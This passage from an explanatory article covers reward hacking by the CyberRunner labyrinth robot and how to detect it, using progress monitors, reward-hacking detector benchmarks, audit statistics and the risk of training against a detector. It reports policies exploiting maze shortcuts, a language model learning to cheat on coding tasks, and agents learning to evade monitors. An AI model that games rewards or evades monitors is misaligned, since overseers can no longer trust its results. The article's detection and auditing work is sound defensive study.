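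The penalty discourages useful new strategies as well as illegal ones. The best hand-designed controller that Gaber and colleagues tried on the labyrinth took 58 seconds on average. A policy that had to stay close to that controller would be unlikely to finish in under 16 seconds, because rolling the ball fast and close past the holes differs from the controller's behavior as much as rolling it through a gap does. Recordings of an expert human would be a better base, but CyberRunner was deliberately trained without any.

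The designer could compare only the ball's positions and ignore its speed. Fast and slow legal runs would then look similar, while positions inside a gap would still stand out. This looks promising for the labyrinth, but the guarantee Laidlaw and colleagues proved wouldn't automatically carry over, because it applies to comparisons of complete states and actions. Choosing the penalty strength would also still be difficult.

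### What the designer has to know in advance

A progress reward capped at the next gate requires the least new information for the labyrinth, because the marked route already shows the order in which to go through the maze.

| Method | What the designer has to know before training |
|---|---|
| Distance around walls | The position of every wall and gap, plus a separate rule for balls that cross a closed gap |
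| Windowed search for the nearest point | The route, and the largest legal advance in one step |
| Gates in order | The route, and how far from it a legal ball may stray |
| Fixed penalty | How to recognise a skip, and an upper limit on what it can gain |
| Constrained decision process | How to recognise a skip, and how many violations are acceptable |
| Shield | The rule in exact form, and how the ball can respond to each tilt |
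| Air hockey method (ATACOM) | A formula for each limit, and how the robot's movements affect it |
| Extra wall or cover | Every place where the ball can leave the route |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | Examples of legal play that are already good, and how strongly to enforce similarity |

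## Detecting shortcuts during and after training

Even with these methods, the robot may find a gap the designer missed, or a rule may not work as intended. Somebody then has to notice the violation in the robot's behaviour.

Researchers usually follow training by plotting the reward of each run, as Bi and D'Andrea did for CyberRunner. This curve rises both when the robot gets better at the game and when it starts to cheat. Suppose that early in training the robot loses the ball after 20% of the route on average, and then half of its runs start to include a shortcut that skips 30% of the route. The average rises to 35%, as it would if the robot had learned to get past the next few holes legally. Once the designer stopped rewarding the shortcut, the curve would fall, and anyone who judged training by the curve alone would think the fix had done harm.

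A sudden jump in the curve isn't a reliable warning either. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained agents in 15 simulated environments and found that reward hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases and suddenly in 24%. A legal discovery, such as a way past a difficult hole, can also raise the curve abruptly.

### What to measure instead

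A monitor should work from the recorded positions of the ball. The simplest measure is progress per frame. CyberRunner's average successful run takes 865 frames, so legal progress averages 1/865 of the route per frame, or about 0.12%. At the speed of 30 cm per second assumed in earlier examples, the route would be about 4.7 metres long, and typical moves would compare as follows:

| Move | Progress in one frame | Multiple of the average |
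|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rolling | 0.12% | 1 |
| Cutting a corner legally (2 cm) | 0.42% | 4 |
| Crossing 10 cm before a U-turn (23 cm) | 4.9% | 42 |
| Skipping 30% of the route | 30% | 260 |

The software can end a run when this number passes a threshold, but a monitor only has to record it. With a monitor, a false alarm means someone has to check the video, but the run isn't lost, so the designer can set a lower threshold. The check still misses skips no bigger than a legal corner cut. It also stops working if the designer adopts the windowed search for the nearest point, because that search prevents the path coordinate from jumping. The monitor should therefore compute its own coordinate by searching the whole route.

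The software can also check whether the ball visited every stretch of the route. If the route is divided into 100 equal stretches, a ball at average speed spends eight or nine frames in each, so a legal run rarely leaves one empty unless the camera loses the ball. Skipping 2% or more of the route always leaves at least one stretch empty, while skipping less than 1% never does. The software should also record when the ball first entered each stretch. Otherwise, a ball that crossed to the second corridor and rolled back around the U-turn could visit every stretch out of order and still pass.

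The designer can also combine these records across many runs and plot the share of runs that visited each stretch. In legal play, this share never rises from start to finish, because the ball must pass through the earlier stretches to reach the later ones. If 40% of runs visited stretch 60 but only 25% visited stretch 45, at least 15% of runs skipped stretch 45. This comparison reveals a shortcut even when every successful run takes it and there is no legal run for reference.

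A ball also needs a minimum time to roll along each stretch. Suppose it enters a 23 cm stretch at 60 cm per second, twice its average speed, and rolls downhill at a tilt of 5 degrees all the way. The formula for a ball on a tilted plate gives a time of about a third of a second, or 18 frames. (The tilt is a made-up example, and a designer would use the largest one the machine allows.) A ball that covers the stretch in clearly less time can't have rolled along it. This check catches a skip even if the tracking software smooths the ball's position, which spreads the jump over several frames. But it misses the skip if the ball waits near the gap for half a second before crossing, because the wait counts toward the time for the stretch.

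The same limit is useless for a whole run because it ignores turning and braking. It would allow a ball to cover all 4.7 metres from a standing start in about four seconds. Past runs give a tighter comparison. The times of CyberRunner's successful test runs varied by about 0.36 seconds (presumably one standard deviation). A 30% skip would save about 4.7 seconds, or 13 times this spread, but a skip that saved a quarter of a second would be indistinguishable from normal variation. A shortcut would also look normal if the past runs already contained it.

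Plots of the ball's track show where it left the route. Bi and D'Andrea published one, of a successful run. Anand and Kothare (2026) published many more plots in *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for a robot, also trained with DreamerV3, that steers a water droplet around a modified BRIO labyrinth. They plotted progress against time for individual runs, drew the tracks of fast, median and slow runs, and mapped the droplet's speed and how long it stayed in each place. A skip would appear as a vertical step on a plot of progress against time.

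The droplet plots showed behaviour that nobody had programmed or explicitly rewarded. At a corner where the droplet tended to stick, the policy rocked the board harder and faster, in one run for more than 10 seconds, until the droplet came free. This behaviour wasn't cheating, but the success rate alone would not have shown it.

A rare shortcut is easy to miss in a few sample tracks. If a robot takes a shortcut in 5% of its runs, three runs chosen at random will all be clean 86% of the time. Drawing all the tracks on one plan of the board works better, as Anand and Kothare did for 19 successful runs around a corner. A single illegal crossing appears as a line where no other run went. A tracking error can produce the same line, though, so somebody has to check the video.

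It makes sense to review videos of the fastest runs first, because skipping part of the maze saves time. A person may also notice a trick that nobody wrote a check for, such as a ball hopping over a wall. People can misjudge videos, as they did with the simulated hand that hovered in front of a ball, but a camera directly above a flat board makes this error less likely.

Checking only the fastest finishes can miss violations, because a ball may cross illegally and then fall into a hole, making the run a failure. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking by coding agents, similarly found that some agents hacked the reward and still failed the visible tests, so a search limited to passing solutions would have missed them. In the labyrinth, the designer can sort all runs, including failures, by progress per second.

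### A person beside the board

Nobody has published how the team discovered the cheating. The person who put the ball back by hand was present throughout the preprint's training run and could have seen the ball arrive in a part of the maze that the robot had never reached legally. The team could equally have noticed a strange plot or an implausibly fast run.

Human observers are good at spotting surprises, but they miss too many to count them reliably. At 30 cm per second, the ball crosses between corridors in about a tenth of a second, and anyone's attention will drift after hours of fetching it. An observer who has seen three skips can't rule out that there were thirty.

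The later open-source version resets the marble automatically, so nobody has to be present. According to CyberRunner's *Reload Mechanism*, the marble blocks the light between an LED and a sensor, and a solenoid (an electromagnet that pushes a rod) then launches it through a tube back to the start. The speaker in the AI Tinkerers talk said people can put this version on a desk and let it learn. The sensor detects only that the marble has arrived, not which route it took.

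A robot that resets itself can also practise for much longer than anyone would want to watch, so the designer has to rely on recordings. The million camera frames from the preprint's training run would fill about 7 terabytes uncompressed, but the time, ball position and path coordinate for each frame would take about 16 megabytes in total. The designer can therefore keep these measurements for every run, along with compressed video of the fastest runs, the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest.

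### Automatic detectors and their errors

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly from their traffic and pandemic simulations to test methods of detecting reward hacking without a rule for each exploit. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones.

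Their baseline detectors let the unknown policy act and compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which they define as

H = ½ × [sum over all actions of (√p − √q)²]

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action. H is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. For example, if the trusted policy tilts left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy does the reverse, H is 0.4. The detector then takes either the mean of these distances over a run or their range (the largest minus the smallest). Pan and colleagues also tried a similar measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

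Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guesses would score 50% on average.

| Task and fault in the reward | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, only part of the road measured | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
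| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The third row covers the case where larger networks left cars stranded on the ramp. Anyone watching would see this at once, but the two detectors that used a mean did little better than guessing. The scores are also rough, because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. In the pandemic task, 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies make 42 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly adds 2.4 percentage points.

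A mean over the whole run would be a poor choice for the labyrinth too, since a skip lasts only a few frames. Comparing the ball's paths will probably work better than comparing actions, because the motor commands may not look unusual. The tilt that sends the ball through a gap is legal wherever a wall would stop it.

A detector also can't flag a shortcut that the agent never takes during testing. Wilkins and Stathis (2022), in *World of Bugs*, therefore distinguish between exploring a video game to find its bugs and recognising a bug when it appears. They provide a platform for studying both problems, with bugs that researchers can switch on and off. The World of Bugs documentation describes a maze where the agent can pass through some walls, chosen at random in each run. Other bugs let the agent see through walls or briefly leave the playable area. The platform records the agent's position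 and produces a second image that marks the bugged regions, so researchers can check a detector's output against the right answer. Wilkins and Stathis don't report error rates for any detector, but a labyrinth designer can test one in a similar way by rolling the ball through known gaps by hand, say 20 times, and counting how many of these skips the software flags.

Shihab and colleagues measured the error rates of six detectors combined, using 2,156 runs from Atari games, simulated bodies, grid worlds and other environments. Experts had labelled 21.3% of the runs as reward hacking. The combined detector found 81.7% of these, and 78.4% of the runs it flagged were reward hacking, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the normal runs.

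This false-alarm rate would be a nuisance when cheating is rare. If a robot skipped in 1% of its runs, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. The paper also gives two values for the overall AUROC, 0.808 and 0.863, so its figures need some caution. A bigger limitation is that the designer must be able to measure the true objective, because the detector for specification gaming compares the reward with it. In the labyrinth, the true objective would be legal progress, and a designer who can measure that can already count the skips.

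Other recent detectors analyze text. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to find reward hacking in 5,021 transcripts of other models' work. The models' AUROC ranged from 82% to 96%, and they wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of the clean transcripts. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long, multi-step transcripts than on the others. The researchers also trained a detector on all but one collection and tested it on the one left out. This training improved detection on five of the six collections but made it much worse on the other. These detectors aren't designed to analyze a marble's track, but the results show why a designer should measure a detector's errors on the robot it will monitor.

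### Training against the detector

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a detector raises an alarm teaches the policy to avoid the alarm, which it may do without avoiding the violation. *hacktrace* (2026), a paper on monitoring coding models, describes this as a feedback loop in which training changes the behaviour that the monitor has to detect. Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used this way has to withstand a policy optimised against it.

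Suppose the labyrinth has ten usable gaps and the robot initially uses each equally often. One detector misses 10% of skips at random. Another catches every skip at nine gaps but none at the tenth, perhaps because glare hides the ball there. Both catch 90% of skips before training. If a skip gains 0.24 and the penalty for a detected skip is 1, every skip is worth −0.66 on average with the first detector. With the second, a skip at the tenth gap is still worth 0.24, so the robot can learn to use only that gap, and the share of skips detected then falls from 90% to zero.

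*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a similar difference in a language model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. When penalised using realistic monitors, the model still learned to cheat in most training runs. Simulated monitors with random errors worked as well or better, even when they were no more accurate before training. The evasion also carried over to monitors not used in training. In one test, accuracy fell by 43% for the monitor used in training and by 30% to 34% for three others. The study tested only one small model, but a policy doesn't need language to exploit a detector that consistently misses the same behaviour.

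A rule that ends the run when it detects a skipped section of the maze is also a training signal, so the policy can learn to take shortcuts that fall just below the detection threshold. The designer should keep at least one check out of training, preferably one that uses different data, such as a human review of the video. Even this check becomes less reliable if the designer keeps changing the training until the check flags nothing, because that process also selects policies whose cheating the check misses.

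### An audit of 50 runs

Suppose a designer wants to check a finished policy using 50 recorded test runs, the number in the preprint. For every run, including the failures, the software computes four things:

| What to compute | When to flag the run |
|---|---|
| Largest progress in one frame, searching the whole route | More than 1% of the route, about nine times the average |
| Which of the 100 stretches the ball visited before its furthest point | One is empty, or the order is wrong |
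| Time taken for each 5% of the route | Less than 18 frames |
| Reason the run ended | The software detected a skip |

Without a recorded reason for ending, a run that the software stopped because of a skip looks like an ordinary fall. The time limit is based on the invented speed and tilt used earlier, so a designer would have to recalculate it for the real machine.

The designer then draws all 50 tracks on one plan of the board and watches the flagged runs. At CyberRunner's speed, the 50 runs last about 13 minutes in total, or less than an hour at quarter speed, so the designer can easily watch the rest as well.

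If the audit finds no violations, the policy may still cheat occasionally. Let p be the probability of a violation in any one run. The chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰, and this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 6%. A policy that breaks the rules in 3% of its runs would still pass the audit 22% of the time. If the audit finds one violation, the upper bound rises to about 9%.

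This calculation assumes that the checks catch every violation. If tests with hand-rolled skips show that the checks catch only 80% of violations, the bound after a clean audit rises from 5.8% to 7.3%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the policy and the board stay the same. A clean audit of the final policy doesn't show how often the robot skipped during training.

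To show with the same confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, the designer needs 299 clean runs, or about 78 minutes of play. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs, or about 13 hours of play, which is practical only if a machine puts the ball back after each run.
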